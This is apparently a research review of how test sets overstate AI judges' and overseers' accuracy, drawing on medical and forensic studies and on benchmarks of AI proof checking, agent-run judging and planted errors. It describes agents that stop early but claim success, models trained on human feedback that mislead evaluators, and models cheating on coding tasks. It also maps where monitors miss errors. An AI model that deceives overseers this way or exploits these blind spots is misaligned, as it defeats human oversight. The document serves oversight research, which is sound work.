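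The 1999 result is better evidence that this kind of selection inflates accuracy, but its interval is narrow partly because the analysis treated a design flaw as having the same effect on every diagnostic test. The 2006 analysis let the effect vary between tests, which made the intervals wider. Anyone estimating the bias for a new kind of test, such as a test of an AI judge, has to allow for that variation.

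Selection can also lower a test's measured accuracy. Researchers reported in 2006 that studies found lower accuracy when they picked patients because a doctor had referred them for the test. They speculated that doctors may send patients with obvious disease straight to treatment and never test patients who are obviously well, which leaves the hard cases. They also noted that doctors may skip the reference standard for clear-cut cases if it is expensive or invasive, so the cases with known answers are the harder ones. AI companies could produce the same effect by paying experts to settle only disputed items.

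The odds ratio can also miss a bias entirely. In the scan example from Cronin and Vickers, it is 14 before and after correction, even though sensitivity falls from 91% to 57%. Neither comparison found a consistent effect of checking only some patients, but the odds ratio is a poor way to look for one because it can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity both change.

Later work mostly supports the direction of the gap. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation in diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2013) found consistent evidence that separate control groups, incomplete verification and the severity of disease affect measured accuracy, usually with stronger effects on sensitivity. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports an exception, a genetic test whose measured accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the studies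 with separate control groups.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis of the Femoral Head* pools studies of AI models that look for dying bone in the hip, and it found higher accuracy in the studies with harder controls. The odds ratio was 423 in the four studies whose controls had other diseases and 111 in the eight with healthy controls, who should be easier to clear. The two groups of studies tested different models on different images, so this does not show that harder controls improve accuracy, but it does show that other differences between studies can easily outweigh the effect of how controls were chosen.

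### Fingerprint tests and real casework

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent print, which someone left on an object by accident, with a clean print from a known person. The examiner can conclude that the two came from the same finger, that they came from different fingers, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Examiners can also decide before the comparison that a latent print is too poor to use.

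Many crime laboratories test their examiners with commercial proficiency tests. Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing*, surveyed 322 examiners who had just taken one. The examiners made few errors and found the test relatively easy, and software rated the prints as high-quality. They said the items most like real casework were also the most difficult, and these items had the lowest-quality prints. Gardner, Kelley and Pan (2019), in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, surveyed 198 examiners and also found that the test was easy and the prints were high-quality, although those examiners considered the test representative of their casework.

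Test designers can include hard fingerprint items with known answers. A tester who collects prints under controlled conditions knows whose finger made each one, however smudged it is. So a lack of known answers need not be the reason the items are so easy.

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave each of 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs chosen to be challenging. To make the pairs from different fingers, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike. Examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of these pairs, or about 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the pairs from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made that mistake at least once.

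These are low error rates for a hard test, and they count against the idea that measured accuracy must collapse once the items become difficult. But examiners could decline to answer, and they did so often. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) reports a newer study of 156 examiners with the same options. The results for pairs from the same finger, as a share of everything the examiners saw, were:

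| Verdict | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 32% | 62.6% |
| Wrong exclusion | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| No conclusion | about 63% | 33.3% |
| Correct, as a share of conclusions only | about 86% | about 94% |

The error rates were similar, but the share of correct identifications almost doubled. Examiners may well avoid mistakes on hard prints by giving no verdict. An AI overseer that is allowed to answer "unsure" can likewise keep its error rate low on hard work while deciding fewer items. The fingerprint figures are a poor guide to the error rate of an overseer that must accept or reject every item.

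Unanswered items can hide errors in another way. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) examined two black-box studies, which score forensic examiners' verdicts without asking how they reached them. Examiners who made disproportionately many errors also left disproportionately many items unanswered. Simulations showed that ignoring this pattern could lead to gross underestimates of the error rate. In the 2025 study, one participant made most of the false identifications, so individual examiners matter as well.

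### Blind tests in a working laboratory

Everyone in these studies knew they were taking a test. The Houston Forensic Science Center instead slips invented cases into its examiners' normal work. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing*, report on 376 latent prints from 144 such cases. The laboratory reached the correct conclusion for 51.1% of the prints and made no false identifications.

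This 51.1% is not directly comparable with the 7.5% error rate in the 2011 study, mainly because the Houston examiners had a different task. They first had to search a fingerprint database for possible matches, whereas the 2011 participants received both prints. The true source was in the database for 302 of the Houston prints, but Gardner and colleagues report that only 41.7% of searches for such prints put it on the list of candidates. The two figures therefore don't show that accuracy falls by some 40 points when examiners do not know about the test.

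Examiners reported no association for about 154 prints whose source was in the database. They had the right candidate on the list and rejected it for only two of these prints. Since examiners correctly matched about 124 prints, they seem to have been right about 98% of the time when the search gave them the right candidate. Some failed searches may have been the examiners' fault, and many of the prints were poor. Still, the search or the prints account for most of the unmatched half, which is weak evidence of how well examiners compare two prints.

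The absence of false identifications in Houston's 376 prints also neither confirms nor contradicts the 2011 rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than one false identification would be expected in that many prints, and finding none is compatible with any true rate up to about 0.8%.

### The effect of knowing about the test

Mammography provides a cleaner comparison, because radiologists from the same group read the same images under both conditions. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each image went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

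The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six laboratory readers. The false alarm rate was 20% in routine work and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. In the terms used for overseers, the open test overstated the catch rate, which was 88% in the test and 70% in practice. Balanced accuracy differed much less, at 80.5% in the test and 75% in practice, because the radiologists were also more willing to raise an alarm in the laboratory.

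The cases were identical in both settings, so the choice of cases cannot explain this gap. Even a perfectly representative set of known-answer items can overstate an overseer's catch rate if the overseer behaves differently during the test. But the study cannot separate the effect of knowing about the test from the effect of cancer's frequency, which was 50% in the laboratory and about 1% in routine work. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to frequency, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. They doubt that motivation was responsible, since radiologists should care more about patients they believe to be real.

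The researchers who ran the 2025 fingerprint study tried to limit one such influence. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) reports that they did not tell examiners that 80 of each person's 100 pairs came from different fingers. An AI judge that sees each item in a separate conversation cannot notice the mix, so the frequency effect may not apply to it. The judge could still behave differently if something in the item or the instructions looks like a test.

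### What carries over to AI overseers

Medical studies reasonably support the direction of the effect that the selection argument predicts, since measured accuracy usually rises when researchers choose clear-cut cases. The fingerprint studies support it less directly, because the commercial and blind tests differ in too many ways besides print quality. Both fields also have examples of biases that make measured accuracy too low, so a tester has to find out how the known-answer items came to have answers before assuming that the score is too high.

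The size of the gap may not be the same for AI oversight. The threefold odds ratio, or six points at a reported accuracy of 90%, is an average over blood tests, scans and questionnaires, and it compares studies that recruited separate control groups with studies that did not. Nothing suggests that a test of proof-checking or code review would have the same mix of easy and hard items, or that an AI judge's accuracy would fall at the same rate from the easy items to the hard ones.

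The medical studies also compare one set of known-answer cases with another. Every patient counted toward sensitivity or specificity had a result from some reference standard, and every print in the fingerprint studies had a known source. Neither field has measured how well its judges do on cases that nobody can get an answer for. A biopsy can also settle whether a faint shadow is cancer without anyone reading the shadow correctly, whereas an expert who rules on a long mathematical proof has to follow the same argument as the overseer. So the gap for AI overseers may well be larger than the one in medicine, but the medical data cannot show by how much.

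## How does an AI overseer's accuracy change as the work gets harder?

AI judges usually make more mistakes on harder work, but the kind of mistake depends on what makes the work hard. They mainly reject more of the correct answers when the problem is hard to solve, and accept more of the wrong ones when the producer is more skilled. The studies chose their items in very different ways, so their figures cannot be combined into a single curve of accuracy against difficulty.

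### Hard problems and skilled producers

The broadest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems and then judge their own and one another's solutions. The problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal or scientific reasoning. Each model tried every problem 64 times. The researchers divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by the models' average success rate.

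As the problems got harder, the judges wrongly rejected a steadily larger share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. This pattern held in all three subject areas and for every family of models.

The likely reason is that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. On hard problems its own answer is more often wrong, and it then rejects correct solutions that disagree with that answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the written reasoning of one judge, GPT-4o. In the hard group, 39.1% of its wrongful rejections contained an error in its own solution.

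Some of the drop in the acceptance rate may come from the scoring. The study counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, and outside mathematics the questions were multiple-choice. Lucky guesses probably make up more of the correct answers on the hardest questions, and a judge that rejects a lucky guess for its bad reasoning is marked wrong. But the acceptance rate also fell in mathematics, where guessing the answer is much harder.

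Producer strength had the opposite effect. As producers improved, the judges' acceptance rate rose slightly and their catch rate fell sharply. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak producer, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, make basic arithmetic errors or stop before giving an answer, and a judge can spot all of these without understanding the problem. A strong model is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

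A test can easily hide a change of this size. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge with those two catch rates accepts 95% of correct solutions from either producer, and that the weak producer is right half the time and the strong one 80% of the time. For 1,000 solutions from each:

| | Weak producer | Strong producer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions written | 500 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 68% | 17% |
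| Wrong solutions accepted | 160 | 166 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Precision | 75% | 82% |

The catch rate falls by three quarters, but overall accuracy falls by only two points. Precision rises because the strong producer makes fewer errors. Still, the judge now adds very little, since the work it accepts is correct 82% of the time, compared with 80% for unchecked work.

Difficulty depends on at least two things: how hard the problem is to solve and how well the errors in the solution are hidden. A test can include very hard problems and still overstate the overseer's catch rate if weak models wrote the solutions. Test sets also become outdated as newer models overtake the ones that wrote their solutions, even though the problems stay just as hard.

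A third factor is the strength of the judge. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, judging performance rose almost linearly with the judge's own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, the advantage of stronger judges mostly disappeared. Balanced accuracy leveled off at about 65% in mathematics, and judges did worse than chance on hard verbal reasoning. These models were fairly weak by current standards, with GPT-4o among the strongest. The results for acceptance rates and producer strength also held for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the longer reasoning changed the pattern for the catch rate. Whether a better judge helps on hard problems is therefore a question for newer studies.

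### From competition proofs to research papers

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tests one method of checking proofs on both competition and research mathematics. An AI model rewrites a proof as a series of short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and then checks each block separately. In the baseline, the model reads the whole proof at once.

| | Competition proofs | Research papers | First Proof |
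|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 200 proofs by AI models | 100 papers by mathematicians | 16 proofs by AI systems |
| Judge | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
| Runs combined | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| What counts as finding an error | Naming the wrong step | Naming the wrong lemma or theorem | Quoting the passage and giving the right reason |
| Known errors found (catch rate) | About 90% | About 60% | 66% (baseline 54%) |

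The first two columns give the fairest comparison because they use the same model and the same number of runs. The share of missed errors rose from about 10% on competition proofs to about 40% on research papers. This agrees with the premise that overseers do worse on harder work, but the two sets also differ in other ways. A paper is far longer than a competition answer. Experts had labeled every step of the competition proofs, while the only known errors in the papers were those their authors had later announced. The announced errors varied in seriousness. One author wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong and that it was no longer clear whether the paper's main result was true. Another announced only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma.

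Length probably explains part of the drop. The block method, which cuts the text into shorter pieces, found about the same share of errors as the baseline on competition proofs, but it did better on papers. If the papers had been hard only because of their mathematics, cutting them up should have helped less.

Both figures may also overstate the judge's accuracy. A judge got credit for naming the right step or lemma even if its objection was mistaken. It also had eight attempts, and an error counted as found if any one of them flagged it. These attempts also produced many other objections, several per paper, that matched no known error. Some of these may have pointed to real errors that the authors never announced.

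The First Proof result doesn't show whether the trend continues or reverses. Its judge did slightly better on research-level AI proofs than the earlier judge did on published papers, but it was a stronger model that could search the web and had more detailed instructions. The scoring was also stricter, and the benchmark's makers had kept only proofs on which the referees agreed. The set contains only 24 errors, so 66% is about 16 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 82% even if the errors are treated as independent. The lead over the baseline is about three errors.

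With additional runs, the block method's catch rate rose from 66% to 71%, but the baseline's hardly changed because it missed mostly the same errors every time. An overseer like this can give the same wrong verdict on a flawed proof in every run, so a tester cannot use its consistency to tell which verdicts to trust.

### Plausible proofs with fatal flaws

Larger numbers come from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*. They collected 888 AI-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors, which destroy the argument, from slips that a small correction would repair. Eleven AI models then judged the proofs. The researchers scored each verdict in two ways, first on whether it was right and then on whether the judge had also given the right reason. Four of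 the results were:

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 55.8% of flawed proofs for the right reason, the highest rate among the 11 models. Requiring the right reason lowered the models' catch rates by an average of 12.3 points. The reason matters even to someone who only needs a yes or no, because a judge that rejects a flawed proof over a harmless line has not found the flaw, and there is no particular reason to expect it to be right about the next proof.

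These catch rates are low partly because the test excluded proofs that were easy to judge. Kong and colleagues had another AI model check each proof several times and kept only those on which its verdicts varied. Ordinary work would contain many more obvious failures, so a judge's catch rate on it should be higher.

The same filter may also have removed some of the hardest items. If the filtering model accepted a flawed proof every time, its verdicts would be as consistent as they are for an obviously correct proof. The First Proof baseline consistently missed errors in this way across runs. A test set built from items on which a judge's verdicts vary can therefore leave out the errors the judge always misses. The resulting score can understate the judge's accuracy on everyday work and overstate it on the most convincing errors.

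Kong and colleagues also report separate results for 91 proofs of doctoral qualifying-exam problems. The models' success at writing proofs fell by an average of 17.2 points from the undergraduate level to the doctoral one, but their flawed proofs were no harder to catch. Counting only rejections for the right reason, ten of the 11 judges had a higher catch rate on the doctoral proofs than on the full set, and the average was 50% against 45%. The average acceptance rate for valid proofs was lower on the doctoral set, at 80% against 85%, though it fell for only six of the judges. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, it fell from 79% to 53%. With only 91 proofs, these differences are uncertain, but they fit what Zhou and colleagues found with older models and easier problems.

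The two studies differ on the value of a better judge. Among the doctoral problems, the models that wrote the best proofs also tended to catch the most flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they were not better judges overall, because some had become too strict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs in the full set, and in 94 cases it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error.

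### Work that people find hard to judge

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers work that is hard to judge, whereas so far "hard" has mostly meant hard to solve. It uses 1,019 recorded runs in which an AI agent attempted a task on a computer or phone. An AI judge reads the agent's actions and comments, looks at the last five screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Three people independently labeled every run, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements.

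The researchers then built a subset of 284 difficult runs, OSReward-Hard. All 27 judges scored 20 to 43 percentage points lower on it than on the full set. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, fell from 89.7% to 69.7%, no better than it would have scored by rejecting every run. The average judge scored 52%.

Because the hard runs are part of the full set, subtraction gives each judge's accuracy on the other 735:

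| Judge | Other 735 runs | OSReward-Hard | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 39% | 81% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 84% | 31% | 69% |

GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.8 are equally accurate on the easier runs but differ by 30 percentage points on the hard ones. A tester who had used only the easier runs would have measured both judges at 97% and might well have chosen the cheaper one.

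The researchers drew most of the hard subset from runs on which the human annotators had disagreed, and had senior reviewers check every candidate again. The drop in accuracy was therefore not guaranteed, as it would have been if they had picked runs that AI judges got wrong. Selecting runs this way makes the result unusually relevant to the selection argument, which assumes that the same items cause trouble for the tester and the overseer, as they did here. If the researchers had kept only runs with a unanimous human verdict, as makers of test sets often do, they would have thrown out most of the items that AI judges get wrong.

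The subset exaggerates how badly judges do on hard runs in general. The researchers looked for failed runs whose records read like successes, and they raised the share of failures from 57% to 70% to show how easily judges are fooled. Most judges lean toward accepting, so a larger share of failures lowers their overall accuracy even if they judge each kind of run as well as before. Balanced accuracy, which fell by 19 to 34 points, corrects for the share of failures but not for the choice of especially deceptive ones.

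Unlike in the two mathematics studies, the catch rate fell for every judge, by between 15 and 52 percentage points. GPT-4o caught 69% of failures in the full set but only 17% in the hard subset. The results probably differ from those in mathematics because "hard" means something different here. A difficult mathematics problem can produce a wrong answer that is easy to recognize, so sorting problems by how often models solve them mixes obvious errors with hidden ones, whereas sorting by human disagreement about the verdict groups the hidden errors together.

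Most of the judges' mistakes occurred when the agent stopped before finishing but said it had succeeded, and the judge believed it. Accepting an incomplete task accounted for two thirds of all errors. Judges also relied much more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judge saw changed it by less than half a point.

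In another result from Sun and colleagues, which does not depend on a hand-picked subset, judges were less accurate on longer runs. The researchers compared eight judges' verdicts with those of a separate benchmark's own checking programs. Accuracy was 76% on shorter runs and 57% on runs of more than 16 steps, and the share of failed runs that judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The researchers think the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task was completed, but in their main benchmark, giving judges up to 16 screenshots did not consistently help. The checking programs can also be wrong, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the programs' errors instead.

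A majority vote among the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to fail on the same runs.

### Seventeen accepted proofs

The best evidence on the other side comes from research mathematics, where an AI verifier appears to have done very well. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system in which some AI agents write proofs and others check them. Experts contributed 18 research projects containing problems for which they knew of no published solution. When GPT-5.5 was the verifier, it accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts who reviewed those 17 found them all correct.

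This result is a counterexample to the idea that AI overseers inevitably fail on the hardest problems. Most of the projects remained unsolved, and they included well-known open problems, so the system must have produced many flawed proofs. If all 197 rejected candidates were flawed, a verifier that catches 90% of flawed proofs would be expected to accept about 20 of them along with the correct ones, but this verifier accepted no flawed proofs.

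An and colleagues call the result a false-positive rate of zero, but 17 correct acceptances out of 17 is a measure of precision. Even if the true precision were only 84%, this result would occur about 5% of the time. That calculation assumes the proofs are independent, but many of them probably resemble one another, since the log of successful runs lists 12 separate statements under a single project on fluid equations. If the 17 proofs carry only as much information as five independent ones, the true precision could be as low as 55% by the same reasoning.

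An and colleagues report no expert review of the 197 rejected proofs, so nobody knows how many of them were correct, or what share of all the correct proofs the verifier accepted. A verifier can achieve perfect precision by accepting only the clearest cases, much as fingerprint examiners keep their error rates low by declining to decide. QED's verifier was strict. It compared the claim word for word with the original problem, looked up every citation and checked each step, and a failure at an early stage was enough to send the proof back.

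GPT-5.5 did well here even though it accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs in the study by Kong and colleagues. Strictness may explain the difference, or the flaws may have been different. Kong and colleagues selected proofs that looked plausible, while many of QED's rejected candidates may have had obvious gaps. An and colleagues found that, without special formatting rules, QED tended to write out the easy half of a proof in full and leave the hard half as a sketch. The seventeen good acceptances show that the verifier could sort the proofs QED wrote, but not how often it would catch a subtle error, because nobody knows how many of the 214 proofs contained one.

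The experts could also have missed the same errors as the verifier. They knew the system had marked the proofs as finished, and two were 15 and 20 pages long.

### Training a producer to win approval

Training can also make a producer's errors harder to catch. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which examines a plan to have AI agents research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. They worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An example is deciding what an experiment on one model implies about the safety of another.

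Training on reviewers' feedback discourages the errors they notice but not the ones they overlook, which it may even reward. The errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that reviewers miss, and another review by similar people will not remove them. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, which reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

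Part of the drop in an overseer's accuracy on harder work follows from arithmetic. Suppose a producer's work contains 900 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. Their overall catch rate is 87.5%. Now suppose training eliminates exactly the errors they caught, leaving 45 obvious errors and 80 subtle ones. If the reviewers are still as good at catching each type, they will catch only 47% of the errors in the new work. The 87.5% measured on the old work is therefore far too high an estimate of their accuracy on the new work.

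In this example, training still cuts total errors from 1,000 to 125, and the errors that reviewers miss from 125 to about 66. The more worrying possibility is that training also teaches the producer to make new errors that look convincing, so that reviewers miss more than before. We can't tell from arithmetic alone whether this happens.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the effect exists but do not measure it. They cite cases of AI models cheating on impossible coding tasks or lying about having finished, but somebody caught those errors. They also acknowledge that many of current models' errors are still relatively easy to find.

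*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured part of the effect by comparing people's judgments of a model's answers before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not necessarily make the answers more correct. On a question-answering task, evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the training used a reward designed for that task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% when it used a general-purpose one. In programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. People also accepted a substantially larger share of wrong answers after the training.

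This supports the worrying version of the argument, at least for those models and tasks. When the researchers trained a model with a reward that did not have the same flaws, its wrong answers misled people far less often. The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding approval that is a poor guide to correctness, which is what Bowkis and colleagues expect on tasks that people judge badly. But the experiment used human evaluators and tasks with known answers, so it does not show how large the effect would be for an AI judge or on work that nobody can check.

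QED's prover was under a mild version of the same pressure. When the verifier rejected a proof, the prover received the objections and tried again, so it could look for wording that would pass. Experts found no errors in the proofs that passed. But the successful runs needed only a handful of attempts per problem, and the prover's underlying model did not change. Training repeats the process over many thousands of examples and changes the model each time, so the model has far more opportunity to find whatever the judge overlooks.

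## Do planted errors stand in for real ones?

A tester who cannot find the errors in realistic work can plant some by deliberately adding mistakes, at known places, to work believed to be sound. Planting errors is the most common way to create ground truth on realistic work, mainly because real errors are hard to collect. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used planted mistakes because natural ones were hard to control, and *Tricky²* (2026) used planted software bugs because collecting enough natural AI-written ones was infeasible. But a catch rate measured on planted errors applies to real errors only if the overseer finds both about equally hard to catch.

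### The perturbed-answer trial

Leike proposed using planted flaws in a randomized trial, like the ones that test new drugs, to find out whether an AI assistant helps people judge difficult work. It has five steps:

1. Take a real request and an AI system's answer to it, such as a question somebody asked ChatGPT.
2. Change the answer to make it worse. The tester could repair a flaw instead, but adding one is usually easier.
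3. Show each evaluator the request and only one version of the answer, chosen at random. Some evaluators work alone and others have an AI assistant.
4. Ask whether the answer is the original or the flawed version or, better, ask the evaluator to find the flaw.
5. Compare the success of the evaluators who had help with that of the ones who did not.

Evaluators see either the sound version or the flawed one, because seeing both would make the task easy and nobody has a sound copy to compare in real use. The flaws also need to be hard for people to notice. Leike suggested having an AI model write them, or having people write them and discarding the ones that other people find.

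The tester knows only that the altered answer is worse than the original. The original may also have flaws, so an evaluator who objects to it may be right. The trial therefore measures the catch rate for planted flaws, but it doesn't reliably measure the acceptance rate unless somebody also checks the originals.

A member of Leike's audience objected that evaluators might detect the tampering instead of the flaw. Any edit can change a text's style or statistics, even if it introduces no error. Leike agreed that the flaws should ideally resemble natural ones and said that removing such clues could be quite difficult. He added that an AI assistant might have a good sense of what text looks like when an AI has been asked to insert a flaw. Asking evaluators to name the flaw helps, but an odd sentence still makes it easier to find. A tester could check for this by making harmless edits to some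 answers and counting how often evaluators object to the edits.

Leike had already tried a version of the trial on summaries written by AI, by people, and by people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. AI-written critiques helped evaluators find more flaws in all three kinds. When a listener asked whether the deliberate flaws were less subtle than the AI's own, Leike conceded that people may add flaws that aren't hard to find.

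### What a tester can plant

Planting an error takes far less skill than finding one. Anybody can change a sign in the middle of a long calculation, and an expert might need days to find the change. A tester who plants an error therefore knows the correct verdict on a hard item without having to work it out.

Planting errors introduces a second selection effect, however, because a tester cannot deliberately plant a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of, or one that every expert would accept as correct. If AI systems make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, testers may not think to plant them. Testers also need sound work to plant errors in, and a conjecture that is still open has no known proof to alter.

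In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one AI model propose errors for research papers and another discard any that looked like typos or were not really errors. They warn that these models may share biases with the AI reviewers being tested. The planted errors could then lean toward mistakes that AI models easily notice, and the test would overstate performance on the errors experts care about most. The team also checked 40 planted errors themselves and judged 33 valid, two not errors and five ambiguous. Invalid errors would lower the score instead.

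The overall catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. The best system in that study caught 71.6% of the planted errors overall, including 85% of flaws in experiments, 83% of false claims, 70% of faulty reasoning and 47% of small changes to the mathematics. If 70% of real errors were small changes to the mathematics and 10% were of each other type, the same system would catch about 57%. A tester who knows the real mix can make this correction, except for types of error that are missing from the test.

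Planted errors can look realistic individually but still be too uniform as a group. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) asked annotators to judge whether buggy programs came from students or an AI model. The annotators mistook 84% of the AI's programs for students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than real ones. But about two thirds of the AI's errors were of two textbook types, whereas 28% of the students' programs were categorized as "Other".

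Planted errors can match real ones when the task is simple. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compared errors that a program inserted into multiplication with a model's own mistakes in 100 worked calculations. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors for each calculation, and in nearly every case at least one was identical to the model's mistake. But a research paper can go wrong in many more ways than a multiplication, which has a limited number of plausible slips at each step.

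### Planted contradictions and withdrawn papers

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI reviewers on planted and real errors. They began with 257 papers from five AI conferences and had an AI model map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depended on one another. Another model then rewrote a passage to contradict the original, introducing only one contradiction per copy. Some rewrites contradicted a paper's main claim and others a minor detail several steps removed from it. This produced 1,164 test items.

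For real errors, they used 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from the preprint site arXiv with a comment explaining why. An AI judge decided whether each review had found the error. Under exact scoring, the review had to identify the same problem as the author's comment, while under loose scoring a similar concern was enough. The systems caught the following shares:

| AI reviewer | All planted contradictions | Planted in main claims | Withdrawn papers, exact | Withdrawn papers, loose |
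|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLR (the researchers' own) | 41.0% | 73.4% | 16.1% | 26.1% |
| LLM-Review | 6.4% | 14.6% | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| AI Reviewer | 6.5% | 11.2% | 9.0% | 13.7% |
| AgentReview | 6.0% | 14.8% | 5.7% | 18.5% |

Teo and colleagues write that every system did worse on the real mistakes. That is true if contradictions in main claims are compared with exact matches on withdrawn papers, but not if the overall averages are compared, since AI Reviewer caught a larger share of the real errors under either scoring rule, and AgentReview did so under the loose one. Main claims are probably the fairer comparison, because authors rarely withdraw a paper over a detail. But exact scoring is harsh when the author's comment is vague. One comment mentioned only "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the judge gave MLR no credit for a review that questioned whether that lemma was correct.

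MLR's drop is large under every comparison, but planting may not be the only cause. Half of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics, while the planted errors were all in AI papers. On the 31 withdrawn papers in computer science, MLR's loose score was 35.5%, fairly close to its 41% on planted contradictions overall. MLR also reads at most ten pages of a paper's main text closely, and its loose score fell from 32% on withdrawn papers of up to ten pages to 14% on those of 21 to 30 pages. So the study shows that a good score on planted errors need not carry over to real ones, but it does not show how much of the drop is due to planting.

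The examples suggest why planted errors might be easier to catch. One paper described a training-free defense against attacks on an image model. In the altered copy, a sentence said that the method required extensive training and offered nothing new. A reviewer could notice this without understanding image models, because the rest of the paper still described the original method. But an author who believes a false lemma will usually build the rest of the argument on it, so nothing in the paper contradicts it. Human raters also found that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not flow naturally from the surrounding text, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

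The withdrawn papers also contain only real errors that somebody noticed, and undetected ones may be harder still.

### Errors of omission

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, drawing on a list of 62 types that ranged from statistical mistakes to unjustified generalizations. The first set was so basic that AI models caught almost all of them. Litvak revised the set several times and found that good errors required deleting text as well as changing it. In one paper, Litvak removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

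GPT-5.5, the best system on the final set, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. For example, one paper was missing its statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. Without those statements, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

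An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so the reviewer has to know what should be there. Litvak cites earlier research showing that AI models are bad at identifying deleted passages even when they have both versions of a document. Some of the seven misses may be more excusable than others, because a paper without a disclosure is not necessarily wrong. But a test that uses only altered passages, like the one by Teo and colleagues, cannot reveal that a reviewer is bad at noticing omissions.

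The score of 71 depends partly on how Litvak chose the errors. The first set would have given a much higher score. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand and says the study's most important limitation is that it is unknown how closely they resemble natural errors. One proposed remedy is to estimate the mix of real errors from those that AI reviewers report in unaltered papers. If reviewers catch only 10% of some type, each one they report would count as ten. As Litvak acknowledges, this fails for types that no system catches. It also assumes that reviewers catch planted and real errors of the same type at the same rate, which is what is in doubt.

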